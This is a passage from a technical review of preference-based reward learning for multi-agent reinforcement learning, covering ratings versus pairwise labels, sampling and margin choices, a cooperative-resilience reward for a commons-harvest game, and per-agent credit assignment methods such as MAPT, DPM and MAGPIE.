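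Ratings and comparisons also treat ties differently. A person can rate two episodes as terrible, but a comparison only lets them say that the two are equal. The loss in R4 depends only on order, so this extra information has an effect only through recordings in other classes. Two recordings with the same rating never appear in the same draw, so the model can give them different returns. A tie in a Bradley–Terry loss, entered as a preference probability of 0.5, would instead pull their returns together. The basic loss in O-MAPL needs a winner for each pair, so GPT-4o's answers of 0 would have to be left out or handled with something like the 0.5 label.

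In tests with simulated labels on six robot-control tasks, R4 learned faster than all four other methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four. One of the other methods used ratings and predated R4, and three used pairwise preferences. Each method received the same number of labels, so a person would have had to watch twice as many recordings for the preference methods. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting labels and way of choosing recordings, but it did about as well without them in two of the three tasks where the researchers checked.

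Kharyal and colleagues then recruited eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two robot tasks. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, sometimes with only one recording in a class, and they often gave different ratings to recordings with similar true returns. R4 still trained better agents than the earlier rating method. The participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study didn't include pairwise comparisons, so it can't show whether ratings are easier or more accurate. It also doesn't show how either method would work when people have to watch a whole team.

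### Which pairs to compare

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ranked 500 trajectories, which form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Only 499 of these pairs are neighbours in the ranking. A formula can produce the ranking by scoring each trajectory once and sorting the scores. A person or language model that only compares pairs would need about 500 × log₂ 500 ≈ 4,500 comparisons. At the price of the O-MAPL labels, a language model's comparisons would cost about $5, but a person would have to watch the 500 recordings about 9,000 times in total. Sorting also assumes that the answers are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

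Once there is a ranking, the designer has to choose which pairs to train on. The researchers tried three strategies:

- **Random sampling** mostly selects trajectories that are far apart, on average 167 places in a ranking of 500. It emphasises broad differences between good and bad behaviour. Only about 8 pairs in a random sample of 2,000 would be neighbours.
- **Adjacent sampling** selects neighbours and emphasises fine distinctions. A model that orders all 499 neighbouring pairs correctly also orders every other pair correctly. But these are the pairs that a noisy labeller is most likely to get wrong, and a tiny difference in score may be an accident of the episode.
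- **Mixed sampling** combines the two, so that distant pairs establish the general direction and neighbours refine it.

Trajectories ranked next to each other can show different behaviour. For example, one team may harvest more and another may share more fairly, yet both may get almost the same score. Comparing such a pair helps the model learn how to weigh harvest against fairness, which comparing an excellent episode with a terrible one can't do.

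The value of random pairs also depends on the mix of recordings. In MisoDICE, about 69% of random pairs contain two poor recordings, 28% contain one poor and one expert, and 3% contain two experts. Most labels therefore compare poor recordings with each other, although the aim is to find the expert ones. R4 avoids this by drawing from every class each time, which it can do only because it already has the ratings.

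The length of the recordings depends partly on the labeller. The resilience formula can't score a short segment from the beginning of an episode, because it needs steps after the disruption, which occurs at step 500 of 1,000 in the ranked trajectories. The prompt in O-MAPL describes a final state, which is much less informative if the segment stops in the middle of a battle. People can judge short segments more easily. When R4 collects ratings during training, it cuts a segment of fixed length from each selected trajectory. Half the time the segment is random, and half the time it is the one with the highest predicted return, which lets the labeller correct the model's most optimistic predictions.

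### How much each pair counts

If the labeller provides scores as well as a ranking, the margin can depend on the scores. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared a fixed margin of 1 with a margin equal to the difference between the two scores.

Take one pair of trajectories with a score gap of 0.05 and another with a gap of 0.6. Suppose the reward model currently orders both pairs correctly and gives the better trajectory a lead of 0.3 in each:

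| Score gap | Lead required by fixed margin | Loss | Lead required by proportional margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The fixed margin is the same for both pairs, so training keeps widening the gap in each. With the proportional margin, the near-tie already meets its target, so only the pair with a large difference continues to change the model.

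The choice between fixed and proportional margins matters most with adjacent sampling. If each of 500 ranked trajectories must lead the next by at least 1, the best must lead the worst by at least 499, even if all the scores lie between 0 and 1. A fixed margin would also space the trajectories evenly, including those whose scores are bunched together. Proportional margins add up to exactly the score difference between the best and the worst, and a model whose returns equal the scores would satisfy all of them.

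A proportional margin is only a minimum, so the model may still put a large gap between two nearly equal trajectories. It also doesn't make a misordered near-tie less influential. If the model rates the worse trajectory 0.1 higher in each pair, the loss is 0.15 for the pair with the small gap and 0.7 for the pair with the large gap, but the slope is 1 in both cases, so both pairs influence the model equally. To reduce the near-tie's influence, the designer would have to multiply each pair's loss by a weight. A weight equal to the score gap would give the pair with the large gap 12 times as much influence as the near-tie.

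It is unclear how much these choices matter in practice. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combined both margins with all three sampling strategies, and the configuration they selected used a margin loss. But their main comparison shows only the best version of each type of reward model and loss, so it doesn't separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the sampling.

A return or a formula provides a score for each trajectory, but a person or language model that answers only "1" or "2" does not. One alternative is to ask how strong the preference is. Kharyal and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which such graded comparisons produced better results than simple choices. A cross-entropy loss can also use the labeller's stated confidence as the target probability instead of treating the choice as certain, so that a hesitant preference calls for only a small gap between the trajectories'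 predicted returns.

Without such information, a model can assign far more certainty to a preference than the labeller had. In one StarCraft battle, the rewards that O-MAPL recovered from script labels gave preferred recordings an average return of 9.25 and rejected ones −8.36. With GPT-4o labels, the averages were 14.14 and −12.87. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the smaller gap implies that the labeller would prefer the rejected recording less than once in ten million comparisons. Bui and colleagues suggest that the wider gap may lead to more decisive training. The wider gap doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels were more accurate, because labels that follow a simple rule are easy to predict even if the rule is wrong.

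## Can rankings of group outcomes teach agents to preserve a shared resource?

In the tragedy of the commons, each agent harvesting a shared resource can gain by taking more, but the resource may disappear if they all do. An agent rewarded only for its own harvest has little reason to take less.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested whether a reward fitted to a ranking of group outcomes can teach agents to preserve a resource. They posted the study in January 2026 and later revised it under a new title.

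### The apple dilemma

The environment is a simplified version of Commons Harvest, a game from the Melting Pot suite of multi-agent environments. Two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid with a tree in the middle that holds 16 apples. Eaten apples grow back, but more slowly when fewer are left. If the agents eat the last apple, nothing grows back and the episode ends.

Suppose two agents share an apple tree, and each apple on it adds a 1% chance per step that a new one grows. With ten apples left, the agents can eat one every ten steps on average without reducing the stock. With two left, they can eat only one every 50 steps. Eating an apple therefore reduces later harvests. The agent that eats it gets the whole apple but bears only part of the later loss, because the other agent would have eaten some of the new apples. If each agent maximises its own consumption, they can exhaust a tree that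 could have fed both for much longer.

The ranked data come from 500 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, in which agents choose their actions at random. At step 500, a disruption removes apples from the tree with a fixed probability but always leaves at least one. None of the agents deliberately shows restraint, so in the best episodes, random movement happened to produce a good outcome for the group.

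The researchers ranked the trajectories by "cooperative resilience". *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) had defined this as a group's ability to prepare for, withstand, recover from and change in response to events that threaten its joint welfare.

### How the score works

The score uses four kinds of indicator, all tracked over time:

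- the number of apples each agent has eaten so far
- the number of apples available
- a Gini index, which measures how evenly or unevenly the agents share the apples
- a hunger index, based on how long agents go between apples

With two agents, there are five curves, including a separate consumption curve for each agent. The method compares each curve with a baseline from play without the disruption.

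It divides the time after the disruption at the indicator's lowest point. The failure profile, F, covers the decline to that point, and the recovery profile, G, covers the period after it. Under the 2024 definition, each profile is the indicator's total over its period divided by the baseline's total over the same period. A failure profile of 0.4 therefore means that the indicator averaged 40% of its usual level during the decline. The score for one indicator is:

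score = (t + F × a + G × b) / (t + a + b)

Here t is the number of steps before the disruption, a is the length of the decline, and b is the length of the recovery period. Suppose the disruption comes at step 500, the number of apples is lowest at step 600, and the episode ends at step 1,000. If the failure profile is 0.4 and the recovery profile is 0.8, the score is (500 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.8 × 400) / 1,000 = 0.86. The steps before the disruption always count in full, so an indicator that drops to zero at step 500 and stays there still scores 0.5.

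The overall score is the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, so a group can't easily make up for one very bad result with good results elsewhere. For example, if a disruption comes early in an episode and four indicators score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the harmonic mean is 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.6, while the ordinary average is 0.75. The effect is smaller in the ranked trajectories, where no indicator can score below 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.75 and an ordinary average of 0.8.

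The 2026 study prints a different formula for the profiles, which divides the disrupted value by the baseline value at each moment and integrates the ratio over time. If the disruption has no effect, the ratio is always 1, so the integral equals the length of the period. In the example above, the profiles would be 100 and 400, and the score would be (500 + 100 × 100 + 400 × 400) / 1,000 = 170.5. The score would be 1 only if the researchers divided each integral by the length of its period to get a time average.

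The mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the calculations, because the study's reported average scores lie between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) prints the same integrals but states that a score of 1 means the group matched its baseline. The lead author's slides from November 2025, *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025), use the 2024 version, which divides one total by another.

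Reproducing the scores still requires knowing which correction to make. Suppose the baseline is 10 apples in the first half of a period and 2 in the second, and the disrupted group has 5 and then 2. The ratio of totals is 7/12, or 0.58, but the time average of the ratios is 0.75.

The 2024 definition also requires indicators that rise with well-being. An ordinary Gini index rises with inequality, so if it doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 after a disruption, the formula would treat the change as an improvement. A hunger index that rises with hunger would have the same problem. The 2026 study describes its Gini index as "capturing inequality" and calls the other indicator a hunger index, which leaves their direction unclear. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used a Gini *equality* index in 2024 and paired an equality index with one for "satiation" in 2025. The 2026 study most likely also uses indicators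 that rise with well-being. If it doesn't, its ranking partly favoured unequal and hungry groups.

However it is printed, the score also has the weakness that it compares a group with its own undisturbed behaviour, which may be poor. A group that keeps four apples on the tree with or without a disruption gets a perfect score for availability, while a group that drops from its usual 14 to ten gets a lower score despite having more than twice as many apples. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues recognised in 2025 that different baselines make groups hard to compare, and constructed a shared baseline to compare people with language-model agents.

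### From the ranking to a reward

The researchers turned the 500 scores into a ranking and fitted a reward to it that depends on the state of the environment. They tried three forms of reward: a weighted sum of handcrafted features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network. For each form, they tried three ways of sampling pairs, and combined each of these with the cross-entropy loss and with the margin loss using two kinds of margin. This makes nine variants per form, or 27 in total.

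The researchers used the learned rewards in two ways. In one, both agents receive the same learned reward and no other reward. In the other, called the hybrid, each agent also receives a reward for its own consumption.

Adding a reward for eating to the learned reward can help. Suppose the learned reward is 0.05 per step for each apple on the tree. An agent trained on this reward alone only loses by eating, so its best policy is to leave the apples alone. Suppose the agent also receives 1 for each apple it eats. When the tree is nearly full and a replacement takes ten steps to grow, the agent loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in learned reward by eating an apple, so it gains overall. When the tree is nearly bare and a replacement takes 50 steps, it loses 2.5 and does better to wait.

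The balance depends on the scale of the learned reward. If the scale were ten times larger in this example, eating would reduce the reward by 5 even with a nearly full tree, and the agent would stop eating again. A ranking doesn't determine the scale, so the designer has to choose how much to weight the shared reward relative to the agent's own.

The researchers trained PPO agents on the rewards for 500 episodes of 1,000 steps and tested them with the same disruption at step 500. Several rewards fitted with the cross-entropy loss led to high resilience scores but overly conservative agents, which preserved the apples and ate very few. The score includes consumption, but if each group is compared with its own baseline, agents that eat five apples without a disruption and five with one get a perfect score for consumption.

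The researchers therefore looked for a configuration with high resilience, high cumulative reward, few episodes in which the agents ate the last apple, and little variation between episodes. The best configuration by these criteria was a hybrid with handcrafted features and a margin loss. This was a sensible way to choose, but the ranking did not determine the final behaviour by itself, because the researchers also had to reject rewards that scored well on resilience but did poorly on the other criteria.

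The researchers chose the features of the winning reward, and the ranking determined their weights. This reward encourages the agents to keep away from each other and to stay where apples are plentiful without competing directly for them.

The slides from November 2025 show how often agents trained on different learned rewards ate the last apple. Random agents ate it in 59.8% of episodes, and PPO agents with the standard reward of 1 per apple eaten did so in 28.5%. Chacon-Chamorro doesn't specify whether the agents with learned rewards were also rewarded for the apples they ate themselves.

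| Form of learned reward | Margin loss | Cross-entropy loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handcrafted features | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Weighted raw state | 4.2% | 39.5% |
| Neural network | 8.8% | 12.2% |

Five of the six rewards led to less depletion than the standard reward. The exception, the raw-state reward with the cross-entropy loss, did worse than having no learned reward. The margin loss did better in every row, but with only one figure per cell, it is hard to tell how much of the difference would remain if the training were repeated.

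The researchers suggest that 500 trajectories were too few for the raw-state and neural rewards, because training has to identify what matters from the whole grid. They describe these rewards as probably underpowered, not fundamentally flawed. This is plausible for the neural network, but a weighted sum of raw positions can't represent a preference for keeping apart, however much data is used to train it. Whether moving right takes an agent away from its partner depends on where the partner is, and a weighted sum gives each agent's position a fixed value regardless of the other's.

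The features clearly contribute a lot, but it is less clear how much the ranking adds. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that the same features don't automatically lead to good policies without the ranking. The most direct test would be to compare the learned weights with weights set by hand, but the main comparison's only baselines are random agents, PPO agents with the standard reward, and QMIX agents.

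### How the agents behaved

To avoid testing only on the disruption they had used to choose the reward, the researchers designed a longer evaluation of up to 5,000 steps with three disruptions. Apples disappear from the tree at step 1,250, regrowth slows temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moves at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900.

When there are several disruptions, the 2024 method averages successive scores and multiplies the result by one plus the change between them. A group that scores 0.6 after one disruption and 0.8 after the next gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while the same scores in the opposite order give 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The rule is meant to reward groups that adapt, but it can also reward a group that simply did badly the first time. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents scored 0.85 after two mild disruptions and 0.97 after three.

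Over 500 evaluation episodes, the hybrid agents scored significantly higher on resilience than the random agents and the PPO agents with the standard reward. They also scored higher on average than the QMIX agents, but not significantly. The hybrid agents ate significantly more apples and kept episodes going significantly longer than all three baselines. They ate the last apple in 66 episodes (13.2%) and usually still had apples at step 5,000.

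The hybrid agents clearly beat QMIX on consumption and survival but not on resilience. The baseline problem may again explain this, because a group that harvests badly without disruptions may have little to lose when one occurs.

QMIX was also a weak baseline. With a reward of 1 per apple, its agents moved to parts of the grid without apples, so the researchers raised the reward to 10. But multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best. If it changed what the agents learned, the training settings were probably poorly suited to the task, and QMIX might have done much better with more suitable ones.

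Standard agents are also a fairly weak baseline for performance after a disruption. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 82,620 experiments, found that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulators often fail to stay robust and resilient under real-world uncertainty. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more recent cooperative methods. They present their contribution as a way to find rewards, which other training algorithms could also use.

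The agents' movements help explain the results. The PPO agents with the standard reward crowded into the bottom-left corner and competed for the same apples, and the QMIX agents gathered in the opposite corner. The hybrid agents divided the space. One roamed widely, while the other stayed near the right-hand edge and moved little as it harvested. The researchers describe this division of roles as emergent but also note that it fits the handcrafted features, which reward the agents for keeping apart. The designers introduced the idea of avoidance, though the ranking may have determined how strongly the agents avoided each other.

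### The larger grid

The researchers then tried the method on a grid of 16 by 16 cells with four agents and three trees. A tree disappears permanently when the agents eat all its apples, and regrowth stops at a total of 16 apples, about the equivalent of one tree. They ranked 400 new trajectories from random agents and fitted a new reward, using the type of configuration that had worked best on the small grid. The evaluation had 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, with apples removed at step 300. The table gives averages and standard deviations:

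| Agents | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Episodes in which the last apple was eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid reward | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 1,923 ± 263 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO, standard reward | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 1,450 ± 625 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 ± 3.47 | 760 ± 361 | 50 of 50 |

Depletion fell from half of the episodes to about one in eight, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance variation between episodes. Consumption and episode length also improved significantly compared with PPO. Both groups ate about 1.2 apples per 100 steps, so the hybrid agents ate more in total because their apples lasted longer, not because they harvested faster.

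The difference in resilience between the hybrid and PPO agents was not significant, but the scores varied so much that the reward may still have affected resilience. With standard deviations this large, reliably detecting a difference of 0.075 would take roughly 500 episodes per method. The spread also implies that some groups scored above 1, which means they did better with a disruption than in the baseline. Some of these high scores may just reflect lucky episodes.

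The episodes also can't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the agents again. In the movement maps for the small grid, one agent is consistently at the right-hand edge, which suggests that all the hybrid episodes there came from a single trained pair.

### Is the evaluation circular?

The resilience score is used both to rank the training data and as a measure of success. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that this is not directly circular, because during training the agents receive only the learned reward, not the score. The learned reward depends on the current state rather than the whole trajectory.

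This reply answers only part of the objection. The agents can't optimise the score directly, but the reward was fitted to reproduce the score's ranking, and the researchers also used the score to choose among the fitted rewards. A high score afterwards therefore shows that the procedure worked as intended, but this test would not reveal whether the score favoured the wrong behaviour.

Episode length, total consumption and the number of episodes that end in depletion provide a better test, because they don't depend on the resilience formula or on a baseline. These outcomes aren't completely independent of the procedure, because the researchers chose the configuration partly for its high cumulative reward and low depletion. But they made that choice on the small grid with a single disruption, and the improvements persisted under the new disruptions and on the larger grid.

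The hybrid reward did well on these measures. The evidence is stronger here than for resilience, where the differences from QMIX on the small grid and from PPO on the large one were not significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the hybrid reward helps agents preserve a resource than that it helps them recover from disruptions. Agents that keep more apples on the tree will survive a sudden loss more often even if they don't respond to it.

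### Conditions for using the method elsewhere

The information needed for the score is easy to get in a simulator, where the researchers have the full state, cause the disruption themselves and can run the same environment without it. A gradual decline in a real fish stock has no obvious starting point, and nobody can rerun the season without the decline as a baseline. The agents in the study also choose actions using the full state, and the researchers leave partial observability to future work.

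Random play may not provide enough good examples in a more complicated environment. On a small grid, random agents sometimes leave enough apples for the tree to recover, but on the larger grid they ate the last apple in all 50 evaluation episodes. The researchers suggest using recordings of people instead. In the 2025 experiments by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, people played a version of Commons Harvest with six trees, slow regrowth, repeated disruptions and a bot that harvested unsustainably. After 1,000 steps, about 60% of the trees survived, and the players tended to leave at least one apple on each. Recordings like these would include deliberate restraint, which the random trajectories lack.

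The 2026 evaluation also has no deliberately greedy agent. An agent that moves at random for 150 steps may waste time or eat a few apples by accident, but it doesn't exploit the other agent's restraint. Every agent in the hybrid group trains on the shared reward, so the results don't show what would happen if an agent trained only on its own consumption replaced one of them. In the 2024 experiments, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues added two greedy bots to groups of PPO agents trained on the standard reward. The resilience score fell from 0.86 to 0.52 as the bots stayed longer.

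## How can the learned reward tell each agent what it contributed?

Suppose a labeller compares two recordings of cooperative navigation, in which three agents must cover three landmarks. In the first recording, agents 1 and 2 each cover a landmark and agent 3 never moves. In the second, agent 1 covers a landmark while agents 2 and 3 wander. The labeller prefers the first recording because agent 2 covers a landmark in it, but the label applies to all three agents.

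A reward model can give each agent its own score and add up the scores to get the team's return. This alone doesn't solve the problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the total. Here are three ways for a model to explain a lead of 2 for the first recording:

| Explanation | Agent 1's lead | Agent 2's lead | Agent 3's lead | Total | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 2 held a landmark | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 |
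| Everyone did a little better | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Agent 3 stood still | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |

The third model fits the label as well as the first, but it rewards agents for standing still. More varied recordings can rule it out, for example if agent 3 also stands still in several bad episodes. But if most of the good recordings come from a team with one member that is usually idle, the labels will still fit the wrong explanation. Researchers have tried to solve this credit-assignment problem by building a better reward model for team labels, asking the labeller to compare the agents, and giving each agent its own labeller.

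### Weighting agents and time steps

*Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the team label and has the reward model divide the credit among the agents. The model, MAPT (multi-agent preference transformer), is a cascade of transformers, which are neural networks that calculate from their input how much weight to give each part of it. MAPT uses these weights to model how events at different times depend on one another and how the agents' actions depend on one another.

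In simplified form, the model gives each agent a score at each step, multiplies it by a weight for the agent and a weight for the step, and adds up the results. Suppose three agents score 4, 4 and 1 at a decisive step and 1 each at a quiet step. The agents' weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the steps' weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The agents' weighted scores sum to 3.7 at the decisive step and 1 at the quiet step, so the total is 0.8 × 3.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.16. The third agent contributes 0.1 of this total, or 3%. With equal weights for all agents and steps, its share would be 17%.

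The model learns both the weights and the scores by fitting the team labels, so nothing directly checks whether it credits the right agent. Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembles one written by experts. But *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAPT's predicted rewards did not match the true ones in a StarCraft battle called MMM2.

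Kou and colleagues used deliberately difficult data, in which policies of different quality controlled different agents in each recording. In a battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots, for example, better policies might control the first Stalker and the first two Zealots in the preferred recording, but the second Stalker and the third Zealot in the other. The team label would then be misleading for the second Stalker and the third Zealot, because worse policies controlled them in the preferred recording.

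The researchers built 24 datasets of this kind, two for each of 12 battles, with 500 labelled pairs in each. They trained policies with ICQ, an offline algorithm. The average return was 8.9 with the true reward but 4.6 with MAPT's reward, below the 5.3 from cloning the recorded behaviour. MAPT's reward did worse than cloning on 14 of the 24 datasets, even though the researchers had also trained it on labels for individual agents.

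These figures are weak evidence against MAPT's way of dividing credit. On one dataset, four reward models all produced an average return of 2.7, which suggests that policy training failed for some reason unrelated to the weights. The results also list identical cloning scores and standard deviations for two battles, so they may contain copying errors.

In a separate, more direct test of the weights, the researchers calculated each agent's weight from its predicted score and checked whether agents with better policies got higher weights. MAPT separated good agents from poor ones best of the four models tested, while two simpler reward models gave many poor agents above-average weights. MAPT can therefore represent differences between agents, at least when it has labels for individual agents. The test doesn't show that it can find these differences from team labels alone.

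*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from comparisons of whole trajectories and uses value decomposition to derive signals for the team and for each agent. Like MAPT, it has to infer each agent's contribution because the labels don't specify it.

### Comparing agents within a trajectory

In *DPM* (dual preferences-based multi-agent reinforcement learning), Kang, Lee and Yun (2024) collect the missing information from the labeller, a language model. The labeller compares whole trajectories and also compares the agents' contributions within one trajectory. In the navigation example, it could prefer the first recording and also rank agents 1 and 2 above agent 3.

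According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every time step. They calculate that for N agents and segments of T steps, each pair of segments needs 2T × N(N − 1)/2 comparisons between agents. With 25 steps, that is 150 comparisons for three agents and 2,250 for ten.

This count overstates the number of questions, because one ranking of ten agents gives all 45 comparisons between them. The language model needs to produce only 2T rankings for each pair of segments, or 50 if the segments have 25 steps, however many agents there are. For 2,000 pairs, that is still 100,000 rankings, which a person could hardly produce. At the O-MAPL price of about a tenth of a cent per answer, they would cost about $110, compared with about $2 for the 2,000 team labels.

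Kang and colleagues report significant improvements over their baselines in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. They designed the method for tasks with sparse rewards, where a team may get no reward until it wins. Comparisons at every step are especially useful in these tasks because they identify helpful actions long before the outcome.

Another version requires less labelling, with one judgement per agent per episode. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* on simulated swarms of unmanned boats, where five pursuers defended an island against five faster evaders. After each episode, the labeller marked every pursuer as good or poor. The researchers then trained the reward model to score each good boat above each poor one, using the Bradley–Terry formula with agents in place of trajectories.

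An episode with three good boats and two poor ones provides 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons, while an episode with five good boats provides none. Comparisons within an episode depend only on the differences between the boats' scores, so they can't show whether the team as a whole did well. DPM gets this information from its trajectory comparisons, and Kim and colleagues get it from the original hand-written reward, to which they add the learned reward at the end of the episode.

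They started with boats that already defended the island well and tried to teach them one additional rule at a time. A script written by ChatGPT applied the rule and produced the labels. The table shows how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and how the boats' behaviour changed after further training with agent labels:

| Rule | Accuracy with team labels | Accuracy with agent labels | Rule satisfied, before and after | Island defended, before and after |
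| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay inside a circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7%, 72.4% | 85.3%, 84.7% |
| Avoid crossing another boat's path | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6%, 45.0% | 85.3%, 89.5% |
| Match one pursuer to each evader | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6%, 59.9% | 85.3%, 88.7% |

Team labels were sufficient for the circle rule, which concerns one boat at a time. Agent labels did better for the two rules that depend on how boats interact, but some of the gap in accuracy may exist because judging a team is a different task from judging one boat. Kim and colleagues also left team labels out of the policy training, so the study doesn't show whether boats trained on them would have behaved worse.

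Behaviour improved moderately, and the results depended heavily on the weight given to the learned reward. The boats still defended the island about as well as before with a weight of 5 or less, but never succeeded with a weight of 25 or more. Labelling errors had less effect on the reward model's accuracy, which was still between 91% and 99% after the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong.

### Can a labeller compare agents with different roles?

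The five pursuers have the same speed, actions and job, so comparing their performance makes sense. Many teams are less uniform. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as DPM implicitly assume similar agents. They call direct comparisons between agents "either meaningless or misleading" when the agents differ in their observations, abilities and roles.

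In the communication task from the particle environments, a speaker knows which landmark is the target but can't move, and a listener can move but doesn't know the target. If the listener reaches the target, neither agent obviously contributed more, because removing either one would have made the team fail.

DPM requires a labeller to be able to compare agents with each other, and Kang and colleagues' results are some evidence that these comparisons can help. StarCraft units share an objective, so a labeller can judge them by a common standard, such as how much each unit did to win the battle. Many of the standard battles also have only one type of unit, or several types that all fight, so good results there don't show whether the comparisons would help when agents have very different roles.

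A comparison can be meaningless or misleading, depending on the labels. Suppose a labeller always ranks soldiers above a medic. A reward model that scores each role separately can fit these labels by giving the medic a low score whatever it does. The labels contain no information about how to be a good medic, but they don't encourage bad behaviour either, because the medic can't become a soldier. They are misleading if the medic ranks above the soldiers only when it moves to the front line, because the learned reward would then encourage it to take risks that suit a soldier.

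Comparing each agent only with itself avoids having to compare agents in different roles, such as a speaker and a listener. Kou and colleagues ask whether each agent did better in the first recording or the second, so three agents need three labels per pair of recordings. Mu and colleagues propose similar labels for individual agents, but they group this method with those that judge only whole teams.

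Comparing one agent across two recordings is also difficult because its teammates behave differently in each. A soldier may survive longer in one battle only because another soldier drew the enemy's fire, so the labeller has to separate the agent's own decisions from the help it received. Kou and colleagues' script avoided this difficulty by ranking the agent higher in the recording where a better policy controlled it, but a person watching the recordings wouldn't have that information.

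### A labeller and a reward model for each agent

MAGPIE (multi-agent preference-integrated learning), a method by Mu and colleagues, learns only from comparisons of an agent with itself. Each agent has its own labeller, who compares two segments of joint behaviour and prefers the one in which that agent did better. Each agent also has its own reward model, which learns from that labeller's answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team's reward at each step is the sum of the models' outputs, and QMIX trains the agents on this sum.

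Suppose the three models in the navigation example score the current state at 3, 3 and 0, and the third agent is idle. MAGPIE gives every agent the sum, 6, so even the idle agent receives the same reward as the others. Its advantage is in how it fits the reward. The third agent's labeller prefers segments in which that agent covers a free landmark, so the third model should give a higher score when the agent does this. The sum then rises too, and QMIX has to infer which agent's action caused the rise.

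Mu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a team that maximises this sum reaches a Nash equilibrium of the true team reward. Two of the assumptions are especially important. The first is that if one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, its labeller prefers the new behaviour exactly when the team's expected return rises. The second is that when an agent's own return rises after such a change, the gain outweighs any harm to the others:

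change in agent i's return + change in the other agents' total return > 0

If an agent gains 3 and the others lose 2 between them, the condition holds. If they lose 4, it fails.

The first assumption is very demanding. A labeller is supposed to watch one agent because judging the whole team is too difficult, but to approve only changes that help the team, the labeller must know how those changes affect it. For example, a labeller watching a footballer would have to know whether a solo run improved the team's chances more than a pass would have. The labeller must also allow for luck, because the assumption relates a preference between two particular segments to the *expected* return, and a better policy sometimes produces a worse segment.

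Under the first assumption, the team can reach a Nash equilibrium by changing one agent's policy at a time. Starting from any joint policy, one agent tries a different policy while the others keep theirs, and it keeps the change if its labeller prefers the result. Each approved change raises the team's expected return, so the team can never go back to an earlier joint policy. If the number of possible policies is finite, the process must stop. It stops only when no agent can improve the team's return by changing alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

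This proof requires infinitely long segments, because a short one may miss later consequences. Mu and colleagues also derive a finite length that is sufficient. It is 528 steps when rewards are between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and returns always differ by at least 1. Their experiments used segments of 3 to 20 steps. They describe the procedure as conceptual, and rely on separate theorems about learned reward models to justify the practical version.

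### How much error the guarantee allows

One of these theorems covers reward models that are slightly wrong. Suppose every model is always within ε of the correct reward. The most that any agent could gain in true return by changing its policy alone is then:

2nε / (1 − γ)

where n is the number of agents and γ is the discount factor. With three agents, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the calculation has three steps:

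1. The summed reward can be wrong by 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 at each step.
2. Over an unlimited number of steps, the discounted errors can add up to 0.03 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.
3. The reward may undervalue a better policy by 3 and overvalue the current one by 3, so the possible gain is 6.

If each agent's true reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 3 / 0.01 = 300, and a gain of 6 is 2% of that. By the same argument, the bound is much smaller for short episodes, about 1.3 over 25 steps.

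It is harder to know whether the error really is 0.01. According to the theorem, the largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. But the theorem builds on a result in which the *squared* error, averaged over the kind of data in the comparisons, shrinks at about that rate. On that basis, halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons, and the error could still be large in situations the comparisons rarely include.

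The theorem also assumes that all the learned models have the same scale. Labels from a fixed rule determine only an order, so one agent's model may have outputs ten times as large as another's. Suppose a change raises the first agent's true reward by 1 and lowers the second agent's by 3. The true sum falls by 2, but if the first model's scale is ten times too large, the learned sum rises by 7 and training encourages the change.

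Even an exact equilibrium may be a poor result, as in Garrido-Merchán's cooperative game. A smaller game with a common payoff shows what this means for the error bound:

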